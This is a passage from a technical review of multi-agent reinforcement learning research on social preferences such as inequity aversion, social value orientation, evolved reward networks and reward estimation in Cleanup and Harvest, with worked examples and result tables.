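Defining a peer group also means choosing how to summarise its rewards. McKee and colleagues use the mean of the other agents' rewards, which can hide a very uneven group. Suppose a prosocial agent has 3 points and the other four agents have 12, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 3, so the prosocial agent's reward angle is 45°, exactly on target. With the median, which is 0, the angle would be 0° and the agent would lose 0.16 on every step in HarvestPatch. An agent with both guilt and envy would lose reward for the one agent ahead of it and for the three behind.

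Both rewards also treat a point as worth the same to every agent. This is harmless in Cleanup and Harvest, where everyone gets 1 for an apple. But suppose the program doubled all of one agent's rewards. If that agent were self-interested, its best policy would stay the same. In a group with social preferences, it would appear twice as rich as neighbours who ate just as many apples. Envious neighbours would start to fine it, and any guilt of its own would push it to eat less. If agents do different jobs and earn rewards on different scales, somebody has to decide how many points from one job equal a point from another.

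The fining beam is part of the game, but the effect of envy depends on it. In the earlier example of a group of five, an agent with envy and no guilt gains by fining a leader who is more than 3.8 points ahead. This threshold is proportional to the number of points the agent loses by firing. If the agent lost 4 points per fine, as people did when they played Clean Up, the leader would have to be more than 15 points ahead.

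### What the agents learned

Neither reward function directly rewards an agent for cleaning the river, sparing an apple or fining a neighbour. The agents learned to do these things because of the effects on their own and other agents' rewards. McKee and colleagues' selfish agents also learned to stop fining one another.

Whether agents cooperate or defect early in training may matter as much as the preference they are given. Hughes and colleagues argue in an appendix that guilt can sustain cooperation only if several agents cooperate early, which they think happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Policing needs early defectors to punish, and they think these appear in Harvest but not in Cleanup. If they are right, changing how the learning algorithm explores could change which aversion works, even with the same weights. The argument would explain why each aversion succeeded mainly in one game,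 but two games are too few to test it.

### Does a built-in preference assume the cooperation it should explain?

An agent rewarded when others eat will tend to help them eat. A critic can therefore object that the cooperation reported in these experiments was built into the agents, and that the real question is where such preferences come from.

Hughes and colleagues reply that they study the biases of individuals and don't give the agents a group objective. They want to find out which of these biases lead human groups to cooperate, and build agents that have them. They write that training every agent on the joint reward "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism on the individual level".

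The objection that cooperation was built into the reward is strongest against altruistic SVO agents, whose reward rises directly with other agents' share. It is much weaker against envious agents. Nothing in their reward favours conserving apples, so a sustainable orchard is a real finding. Even a prosocial preference doesn't guarantee cooperation, since populations with a 45° SVO earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

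The reply also has a weakness, because both teams chose the preference weights that gave the group the best results, even though no agent learned from the group's total reward. An engineer who wants a cooperative system can accept this. But an explanation of human cooperation should use weights measured in people, and the agents' envy weight is more than ten times the human average.

### Evolving the reward

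Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-written penalty with a small neural network and let evolution set its weights. The network's output is an intrinsic reward, which the program adds to the game's reward:

u_i = v₁ max(w₁·f_i + b₁, 0) + v₂ max(w₂·f_i + b₂, 0).

In the main version, f_i lists the reward traces of all five players, starting with agent i's own. w₁ and w₂ each contain five weights, one per trace, so evolution has 14 numbers to set in total. With suitable weights, one term can measure how far the agent is ahead of the average of the other players, and the second how far it is behind, which gives a simple form of guilt and envy. The formula can't compare the agent with each of the four other players separately, as the Fehr–Schmidt formula does with eight terms. But it can reward an agent simply when the group earns more.

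A population of 50 agents learns policies by reinforcement learning, while evolution runs more slowly. Every so often, the program replaces less successful candidates with copies of more successful ones and makes small random changes. It measures success by a running average over roughly the last thousand episodes. The results depended on which agents played together and whether they shared a reward network.

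| Reward network | Who plays together | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random agents | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Agents of similar cooperativeness | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random agents | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Agents of similar cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five players | Random agents | Very high | Very high |

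When each agent has its own reward network and meets random partners, evolution favours selfish networks. If a network leads its agent to clean the river, apples grow for all five players, but the agent has less time to eat them. Its partners therefore earn more, and the program copies their networks.

Matching agents by cooperativeness changes this, because most of the apples a cleaner provides go to other cleaners. In Cleanup, the program ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in the last episode. In Harvest, it ranked an agent as more cooperative the further its return fell below the group's mean. The Harvest measure is crude, because an agent that is merely bad at collecting apples counts as cooperative. Matching didn't help agents without reward networks, probably because they had no reason to clean, so there were hardly any cleaners to match.

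With a shared reward network, the program doesn't need to identify cooperators. In each episode, all five players receive the same reward network but have different policies. The program selects policies by each player's own return and reward networks by the group's total return. This worked as well as matching cooperators with each other, and as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues set by hand.

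But sharing the network also removes the main obstacle to the evolution of altruism, because no player can carry a more selfish network than its partners and profit from their restraint. The success of the shared network therefore shows that selection between groups can find a useful preference, but not that the preference could survive against selfish mutants within a group. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared network could represent a cultural norm that spreads according to how well the groups holding it perform.

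Hughes and colleagues had left open whether evolution would produce inequity aversion. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it seems not to have. The evolved weights on the traces (w₁ and w₂) varied a lot but tended to be positive. A term with only positive weights adds up everyone's recent rewards, whereas comparing the agent with the others requires weights of opposite signs. In Cleanup, one of the two terms had almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding.

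In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large and had opposite signs. Such a network can reward the group's income up to some level and penalise it beyond that, which would discourage over-harvesting. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that Harvest needed a more complex reward to prevent over-harvesting.

The designers still chose the inputs, the size of the network, the trace decay of 0.975 and the measure of success. The measure of success matters most, because selecting reward networks by the group's total return reintroduces a group objective. This objective acts through evolution, and no agent learns from it directly.

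Wang and colleagues' forward-looking version generally gave worse and less stable results, probably because agents estimate future reward poorly until they have learned to predict it. In Harvest, it also led to more fining and less equality. So even when evolution can tune a preference, the results still depend heavily on the information the designer feeds into it.

### Learning to share rewards

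Another approach lets preferences change during an agent's own training. In RESVO, the method introduced by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, each agent learns how much of its reward to pass on to every agent, including itself. If s_ij is the share that agent i passes to agent j, agent j learns its policy from

s_1j r_1 + s_2j r_2 + … + s_Nj r_N.

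The shares lie between 0 and 1 and can change from step to step. Li and colleagues treat the shares an agent *receives* as its social value orientation, so the term no longer means an angle chosen in advance.

In each round of training, the agents first update their policies using the shared rewards and play again. Each agent then adjusts the shares it gives to increase its own extrinsic reward under the new policies. A collector in Cleanup can learn to reward a cleaner because the cleaning brings the collector more apples. The objection that altruism is built in applies less to this method than to a fixed angle, since an agent learns to give only if giving benefits it.

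An agent gives up unusually little when it shares its reward. Its shares needn't add up to 1, so it can keep 0.6 of an apple's reward and pass 0.5 to a cleaner, which turns one point into 1.1. When the agent decides whether the gift was worthwhile, it counts the full extrinsic reward of its apples, without subtracting what it passed on. Agents might learn to give less if they had to give up whatever they passed on.

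RESVO also pushes the agents into a fixed number of roles, k. The shares can be arranged in a table with one row per receiving agent, and the method penalises tables whose rows can't be built from k basic patterns. Each agent's policy receives that agent's recent rows as input, and another training term encourages agents to behave in ways that match their roles.

Li and colleagues compared RESVO with three other methods in which agents learn to transfer rewards. In LToS, agents learn reward shares and policies together. D3C adjusts the shares to improve the worst stable outcome. In LIO, agents learn to send one another incentives.

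| Game | Number of roles, k | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 agents | 1 | RESVO reached stable cooperation; LIO's cooperation fluctuated, and that of LToS and D3C broke down |
| Escape Room, 3 agents | 2 | RESVO learned fastest; D3C and LIO needed about four times as much experience, and LToS got stuck |
| Cleanup, 2 agents | 2 | With RESVO and LIO, one agent cleaned and one collected; with LToS and D3C, hardly anyone cleaned |
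| Cleanup, 10 agents | 2 | RESVO earned about twice as much as LIO |

In two-player Cleanup, the collector kept transferring reward to the cleaner, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents stopped sharing reward once they cooperated reliably. The second result is surprising because without transfers, each agent could gain immediately by defecting. The agents see what both did in the previous round, so they may have learned to retaliate. Testing them against a partner that always defects would show whether they had.

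Li and colleagues still set the number of roles, k, by hand, using what they knew about each game's best division of labour. In ten-player Cleanup, three or four roles also worked well, but performance fell sharply when k was much too small or too large. With one role, all ten agents received similar shares and took on similar roles. With nine, their roles became close to random, and some agents did nothing useful.

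The roles can also be unfair. RESVO tends to keep the same agents in the same jobs. This helps ten agents coordinate, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves some with less extrinsic reward than others. They added the rank constraint to improve the division of labour, and it does not encourage equal returns.

### Drawing preferences at random

A designer who doesn't know which preference to choose can train agents on many. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) gave agents new random social preferences in every training episode, then tested them without any, so that they played the original game for their own rewards.

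At the start of an episode, the program randomly divides the agents into teams, some of which may have only one member. For each agent, it then draws a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent values itself and another for each teammate, and rescales these numbers to add up to 1. An agent given 0.9 for itself and 0.3 for its only teammate learns from 0.75 of its own reward plus 0.25 of its teammate's.

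Each agent sees only a noisy version of these numbers, and the amount of noise differs from agent to agent. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend has to judge by the partner's behaviour. Baker expected agents trained this way to learn to react to one another, and tested the idea in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Preferences and noise in training | Behaviour in the original game |
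|---|---|
| No social preferences | Both agents always defect |
| Different noise levels, different noisy readings | Agents cooperate with each other and retaliate against a constant defector |
| Same noise level, different noisy readings | Agents cooperate, but often with a constant defector too |
| Same noise level, same noisy reading | Both agents always defect |

The last two rows show that noise alone isn't enough and that the agents need different information about their relationship. Baker also found it crucial that agents sometimes play against earlier versions of one another's policies, which exposes them to more varied behaviour.

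Madhushani and colleagues' selfish learners always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, probably because their training partners never reacted to them. Baker's agents and their partners learned to react to each other during training, so an agent that defected could lose its partners' later cooperation.

Reputation was harder to learn. In a group of three, agents could watch a stranger play before meeting it, and they usually copied how it had treated others. When they had to remember over a longer period who had cooperated, they cooperated more with the cooperative partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but were far from consistent.

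Learning to form teams can harm the agents left out. In *Oasis*, a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, Baker's method raised the average reward and reduced deaths. But with high noise in training, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two kept it away from the food.

In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker's agents earned returns similar to those in earlier papers, although the learning algorithms differ too much for a direct comparison. Noise made no important difference in either game, so random prosocial preferences were enough. This may be because the games already give agents plenty to react to, such as dirty water or a shrinking patch of apples.

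Instead of picking one preference, the designer picks the range from which the program draws. Baker calls the choice of distributions "rather arbitrary" and used the same settings in every game, which is a practical advantage over weights that need tuning each time. The choices still affect the results. In one game, teams were less stable when the program randomised all the relationships instead of dividing agents into teams first. The main experiments excluded preferences for harming others, and Baker later found informally that including them made reputations emerge more reliably.

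### Estimating altruism from behaviour

The reverse problem is to infer agents' preferences from their actions. If researchers could do this for people, they could measure social preferences in the same kind of game the agents play. This is difficult because several motives can produce the same action. For example, a player may clean the river because it likes cleaning or because it wants others to have apples.

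Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agent i acts on

R_i = r_i + λ_i r̄.

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, which the researchers don't know, r̄ is the mean of the others' rewards, and λ_i is the agent's altruism level (not the trace decay). This is the weighted-sum SVO reward on a different scale, with λ_i equal to tan θ. An agent with λ_i = 0 is selfish, and λ_i = 1 corresponds to θ = 45°.

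Their solution is to observe each agent in more than one group. If a player cleans as much among partners who eat apples as among partners who don't want any, enjoyment of cleaning explains the player's behaviour better than altruism does. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that two sufficiently different groups per agent are enough to determine the altruism levels exactly, and the agents' own rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that researchers know the agents' policies perfectly and that each agent favours better actions over worse ones to a known degree, given what the others do.

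With limited data, they estimate the levels by Bayesian inference, which weighs each possible set of rewards by how well it explains the evidence. One version calculates how agents with those rewards would behave in equilibrium and compares this with the recorded actions. The other, which they prefer, first estimates the agents' policies from the recordings and then looks for rewards under which those policies are close to optimal. It is faster and doesn't require the agents to be exactly in equilibrium.

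They tested both on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, using 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

| Method | Error in altruism, several groups | Error in altruism, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Equilibrium | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an earlier method | not tested | 3.313 |

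The true levels ranged from −5 to 5. If a random guess is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, an error of 0.024 corresponds to being wrong by about 0.6. An error of that size hardly matters for a strong altruist, but an agent with a true level of 1 (45°) could be estimated at anywhere from about 20° to 58°. In Cleanup, returns change sharply a little above 45°, so predicting how such an agent would affect a group would require a more precise estimate.

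The equilibrium version did well even with one group, but it was less reliable in four-player games. It had an advantage in these simulations because the agents' behavior matched its assumptions, which may not be true of people.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also used the preferred version in a small cooking game with three chefs who worked in pairs and were all slightly antisocial. They estimated each chef's rewards from its behaviour, then trained an artificial partner to help or hinder a chef to any chosen degree. The partner behaved almost like one given the chefs' true rewards. A partner can't reliably help a chef if the estimate of that chef's rewards is wrong, and one trained with MAMQL's estimates didn't help its chef more as its altruism setting increased, and sometimes helped less.

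With this method, the designer still has to choose the formula. A single altruism level can't describe an inequity-averse agent, which is generous when ahead and competitive when behind. The level estimated for such an agent would depend on how often it was ahead or behind in the recordings. The model also assumes that agents know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone, which would often be wrong for people.

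Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that all agents choose their best actions with the same consistency, which is another form of the assumption that a point is worth the same to every agent. In their model, an agent that is twice as consistent as its partner can't be distinguished from one whose rewards are twice as large. Treating the extra consistency as larger rewards would halve the method's estimate of the partner's altruism.

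## Must agents be told each other's rewards?

An inequity-averse or SVO agent needs to know what the other agents have earned to compute its intrinsic reward. A simulator can supply those numbers, but they are usually unavailable in the real world. Mohamed and colleagues point out that people don't see how rewarding an experience is for somebody else, and that cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Agents could also misreport their rewards. In Cleanup, an agent that under-reported its apples might get neighbours who are averse to earning more than others to clean for it.

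*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* raised this objection in 2018, but most later reward designs still assume that agents know each other's rewards. For example, Wei and colleagues' reward, which combines altruism and fairness, takes the other agents' returns as an input. Hughes and colleagues' agents need this information even after training, because they observe everyone's reward trace while they play.

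In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tested agents that work out the others' rewards for themselves, using what they have learned about their own.

### Estimating rewards from one's own experience

The method uses *transitions*. A transition consists of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. During training, each agent receives everyone's transitions but only its own rewards. Agent i then does the following:

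1. It trains a neural network, f_i, to predict its own reward from its own transitions, by minimising the squared error.
2. It applies the same network to agent j's transitions, which gives an estimate of what agent i would have earned in j's place: r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j′).
3. It adds up these estimates in a reward trace for each agent, e_ij, as earlier methods do with true rewards.
4. It puts the traces into the usual inequity-aversion or SVO formula, which stays the same.

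The network can handle another agent's transitions because every observation is centred on the agent it belongs to, so eating an apple looks much the same whichever agent eats it.

An agent that settles into cleaning the river stops eating apples, so its network could lose what it learned about their value. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded transitions and keeps training the network on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the network learns.

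The estimates are averages, which can hide inequality. Suppose another agent is equally likely to have earned 0 or 2, and the transition doesn't show which. The network predicts 1, so an agent that earned 1 computes no inequality, although the true gap is 1 in either case.

### Why past earnings misjudge a cleaner

A reward trace includes only rewards an agent has already earned. In a group of two, an eater and a cleaner, suppose each trace keeps 0.975 of its value per step. The eater gets an apple every ten steps, so its average trace is 4. The cleaner has eaten nothing for a long time, so its trace is 0. At a guilt weight of 0.1, the eater's penalty averages 0.4 per step, four times its income from apples.

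But suppose the cleaner has just finished, and fresh apples are growing beside it while the eater's corner of the orchard is nearly bare. The cleaner is about to do well, but its trace does not reflect this.

Mohamed and colleagues correct for this with a *look-ahead*. Agent i already has a *critic*, the part of its network that estimates future reward from an observation. It applies this critic to agent j's next observation and adds the result to j's trace:

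x_ij = e_ij + [(1 − γ) / (1 − γλ)] γV_i(o_j′).

The fraction puts the trace and the discounted future income on the same scale. With γ = 0.99, a steady income of 0.1 per step produces a trace of 4 and a discounted future income of 10. The fraction is 0.4, and multiplying 10 by it gives 4.

Say that the eater's critic values its own position at 5 and the cleaner's at 14.

| | Trace | Look-ahead | Total |
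|---|---|---|---|
| Eater | 4.00 | 1.98 | 5.98 |
| Cleaner | 0.00 | 5.54 | 5.54 |
| Eater's lead | 4.00 | | 0.44 |

The eater's penalty falls from 0.4 per step to 0.04, so the eater no longer has a strong reason to stop eating. This correction depends on the critic assigning a higher value to the cleaner's position than to the eater's. If the critic assigned both positions the same value, the look-ahead would add the same amount to each, and the eater's lead would still be 4.

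### Changing the reward or the policy update

An agent can use its estimates of other agents' rewards in two places. The simpler choice is to add the social term to its own reward, as Hughes and colleagues do with true rewards. The critic then learns to predict the social term too, so a bad estimate affects both the critic and the policy.

The alternative leaves the reward alone and changes how strongly each action is reinforced. An actor-critic algorithm normally gives an action a score, which is positive if things went better than the critic predicted. In this version, agent i also scores the other agents' transitions, using its own reward network and critic. A benevolent agent then reinforces its action according to

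own score + α × mean of the others' scores.

Suppose an agent cleans and gets a score of −0.2, while its neighbours find apples and average 0.5. At α = 3, the combined score is 1.3, so the agent becomes more likely to clean.

This method suits benevolence better than inequity aversion. When an inequity-averse agent is ahead of a neighbour, the method moves some weight from the agent's own score to the neighbour's, but the agent loses no reward for being ahead and has little reason to stop. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents earned 590 with this method and 1,353 when the reward included the estimates and the look-ahead was used.

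The SVO policy update limits how much weight an agent can give to others relative to itself. This ratio is α sin θ / (1 + α cos θ), which stays below tan θ however large α becomes. At θ = 60°, the ratio is 1.24 when α = 5, and its upper limit is about 1.73.

Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the policy-update version doesn't maximise any fixed social objective. The evidence for it is therefore mainly experimental, whereas an agent with a social term in its reward is trained to maximise an objective that a designer can write down.

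### Clean Up: more equal groups at some cost in output

These are the results for groups of five that could see the whole map, next to the true-reward results from the same experiment.

| Preference | Information about others' rewards | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |
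| SVO | True rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 65 |
| SVO | Estimates in the policy update | 1,205 | 84 | 210 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolence | Estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Benevolence | Estimates in the reward | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |

Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead each got about a fifth of the apples. They also split the cleaning fairly evenly, with the two poorest agents doing 51% of it, compared with 40% under an equal split. Their output was about 12% below that of the benevolent true-reward groups, the most productive in the table, but their Nash welfare was 270, compared with 70. The loss in output could be larger than 12%, because an SVO setting with true rewards, selected during tuning for its Nash welfare, averaged 1,710 apples in the final runs, though with a wide 95% interval of ±499.

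Agents with estimated rewards outperformed inequity-averse agents with true rewards, but only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their output. Without it, they would have earned less than the 964 that the true-reward groups earned, so the comparison doesn't show that estimates are better than true rewards.

Benevolent groups that used the estimates in the reward split into eaters and cleaners, just as the true-reward groups did. Results were more equal when agents used the estimates in the policy update. True rewards might have the same effect there, but the true-reward agents used them only in the reward.

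With seven agents, the look-ahead can't explain why inequity-averse groups did better with estimates than with true rewards. Groups using estimates earned 1,006 with the look-ahead and 1,069 without it, while true-reward groups earned 345. The advantage might come partly from the guilt weight, which tuning set at 0.1 for agents with estimates and 0.03 for those with true rewards, or from starting training without a social term, which only the agents with estimates did. With three agents, the true-reward groups did better, earning 820 against 664, though the lower figure varied a lot between runs.

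### Escape Room: cooperation without taking turns

In Escape Room, inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards reached the best possible total of 17, the same as with true rewards. Benevolent agents using the policy update averaged 15.7. At least one version of the method reached the optimum at every group size tested, from two to twelve agents. But with five agents, only three of the 16 versions came within 10% of the optimum, so a designer would need to know which version to choose.

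The look-ahead also helps in this game because agents that never reach an open door never see its reward, so their networks can't recognise it when another agent gets it. Without the look-ahead, benevolent agents that used the estimates in their reward stayed at zero. Guilty agents did not need it, probably because an agent loses a point when it pulls the lever, which immediately puts the others ahead.

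Even in successful groups, the same three agents lost points by pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a *standing ledger*, a running average of every agent's estimated returns over many episodes. The more an agent has been ahead, the less it gains from further rewards. With the ledger, inequity-averse groups of five shared the work of pulling the lever on all eight random seeds, and the lowest-scoring agent went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining 1.27.

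The collective return fell to 13.1 because the agents shared the lever-pulling without coordinating whose turn it was. In one set-up, each agent pulled the lever on the first step with probability 0.35. Exactly three of the five agents pulled it 18% of the time, as expected if they chose independently.

### Commons Harvest: true rewards produce more

Benevolent agents using the policy update earned 416 in Commons Harvest, about twice the 211 of self-interested agents. They also ate their apples about four times later in the episode on average, which suggests they had learned some restraint. Agents given each other's true rewards still earned more, with 657 for benevolence and 744 for SVO.

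The estimates were weakest in this game. To save training time, the reward network reused image features that had been trained for the policy. The fining beam makes rewards harder to estimate because the network is trained to minimise squared error. Missing a loss of 50 adds 2,500 times as much to that error as missing an apple, so training does little to improve the estimates for apples.

In this game, estimates raised output but did not help the worst-off agent. The groups with estimates were more equal than the true-reward groups, but their poorest agent earned only 8.5, compared with 28 in self-interested groups. Nash welfare was 36 with estimates, below the 42 in the control that only rescaled each agent's own reward.

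### Why the look-ahead fails with a limited view

When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, inequity aversion with estimates and the look-ahead collapsed. These are the Clean Up returns for agents without memory:

| Information about others' rewards | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |
| Estimates | 111 | 0 |

The look-ahead caused the collapse even for agents that knew the true rewards. Bad estimates don't explain it, since the estimates still correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 to 0.99. The difference between 573 and 111 is harder to interpret, because the true-reward agents had settings tuned for them, while the agents with estimates kept weights tuned for use with the look-ahead.

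An agent's critic has learned to value only the views the agent itself has had. In the earlier example, the cleaner's window might show mostly river, with its new apples just out of sight. If the eater's critic valued that view at zero, the look-ahead would add 1.98 to the eater and nothing to the cleaner. The eater's apparent lead would grow from 4 to 5.98, so the correction would make the misjudgement worse.

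Benevolence in the policy update held up much better. Its groups earned about 1,280 in Clean Up without memory, almost the same as with the full map, and 1,725 with memory. A wrong value in the update adds noise to the reinforcement of an action but doesn't create a lasting penalty for being ahead. True-reward groups produced more in both cases but left their poorest agent with nothing.

The groups that used estimated rewards were not always fairer than those given the true ones. In Commons Harvest, when agents had memory and trained for twice as long, only the benevolent agents given true rewards kept improving. In one of their settings, the poorest agent ended up better off than in any group that used estimates.

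### When agents value apples differently

An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own experience assumes that they value what it values. To test this assumption, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 point to the rest. Each agent then credits the others with whatever an apple is worth to itself, so its estimates are wrong for agents in the other group.

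The groups with estimates remained more equal. Under inequity aversion, their poorest agent earned 224, compared with 117 in the groups with true rewards. Under benevolence, it earned 101, compared with 1.

No group divided the apples according to how much each agent valued them. The two agents with the higher value ate about as many as the others, so their returns were about twice as high. Agents with true rewards had reason to divide the apples differently. Benevolent ones could have raised the total return by leaving more apples to these two, while strict equality of returns would have required the two to eat half as many as the others.

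This makes the test weak. The true-reward agents were also ignoring the difference, so the test couldn't show whether self-reference leads agents to ignore it. Mohamed and colleagues had kept the weights tuned for equal values, and they note that a better test would use true rewards with a strong penalty for being ahead.

Equalising raw rewards may be the wrong goal when agents earn different amounts for the same apple. In *Fairness over Equality*, ten agents played a version of Harvest in which each apple was worth 0.5 points to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving. Under SVO, they aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, which reduced the reward gap but didn't make anyone harvest more carefully.

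The paper's remedy rescales each agent's trace by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far:

ê_i = (e_i − e_i,min) / (e_i,max − e_i,min).

If a low-reward agent has a trace of 2 and a range from 0 to 4, and a high-reward agent has a trace of 6 and a range from 0 to 12, both score 0.5, so the envy and guilt terms between them are zero. Together with two other changes, this normalization removed the targeted attacks. But the scores can be misleading early in an episode, because an agent that has just eaten its first apple is at its own maximum and scores 1, the same as a neighbour at the peak of a long harvest.

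### What the method still needs

Mohamed and colleagues' agents don't need each other's rewards, but they do need a lot of other information during training. Agent i receives agent j's observations, even when j is outside its view. Agent i couldn't get these by watching j, so the method is closer to training in a shared simulator than to learning by watching others. After training, each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations.

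The agents must also find similar events rewarding, and those events must be visible in the transitions. If one agent were rewarded for apples and another for clean water, neither could learn the other's reward from its own experience. Computation also grows with the number of agents, because each agent has to evaluate every other agent's transitions. Five agents need 20 evaluations per step, and twelve need 132.

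Mohamed and colleagues also used every agent's actual rewards to choose the social weights, by comparing the collective returns and Nash welfare calculated from those rewards. If nobody could see these rewards, the designer would need another way to tune the weights.

### Other ways round the assumption

*Fairness over Equality* reduces, but does not eliminate, the information agents need about each other's rewards. An agent reads the rescaled traces of the agents it can see. For those it can't see, it copies the most recent estimate held by a visible neighbour, so estimates of each agent's income spread through the group. This suits agents that see only part of the map, but it still depends on neighbours reporting their incomes honestly.

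*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* drops the comparison of rewards entirely and pays an agent for affecting what others do. The agent learns to predict its neighbours' next actions, then asks how those predictions would change if it had acted differently. Suppose that a neighbour heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if the agent moves and 0.1 if it stays, and that the agent does each half the time. The neighbour's average probability is 0.5, and the influence reward is the divergence between the two distributions:

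0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The reward is 0 if the neighbour ignores the agent. In one Cleanup run, an agent with this reward learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so its movement signalled to the others that apples had grown outside their view. In Cleanup and Harvest, groups with influence rewards earned more than the paper reports for inequity-averse groups. However, the reward is the same whether the influence helps or harms the neighbour, so it gives agents no general reason to cooperate.

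Agents can also give part of their own reward to those who help them, as in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024). To set a partner's share, each agent estimates how much better off the partner's action left it than the actions it expected from that partner would have, on average. It divides this difference by the gap between how well off the partner's best and worst possible actions would leave it, and by the number of other agents.

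Suppose an agent in a group of two values its situation at 12 after its partner cleans. It had expected 10, and the partner's possible actions range in value from 5 to 13. The agent gives its partner (12 − 10) / (13 − 5), or a quarter, of its reward. If the partner's action is worse than expected, the agent gives nothing.

Kong and colleagues' agents predict a partner's actions by first estimating, from their own observations, what the partner sees. They therefore don't need the partner's observations, which Mohamed and colleagues' method requires, but they still need to know every agent's actions. They give gifts only to partners that benefit them more than expected, and stop when a partner becomes uncooperative. This partly protects them from exploitation, but an agent that is badly off and has nothing to offer receives nothing.
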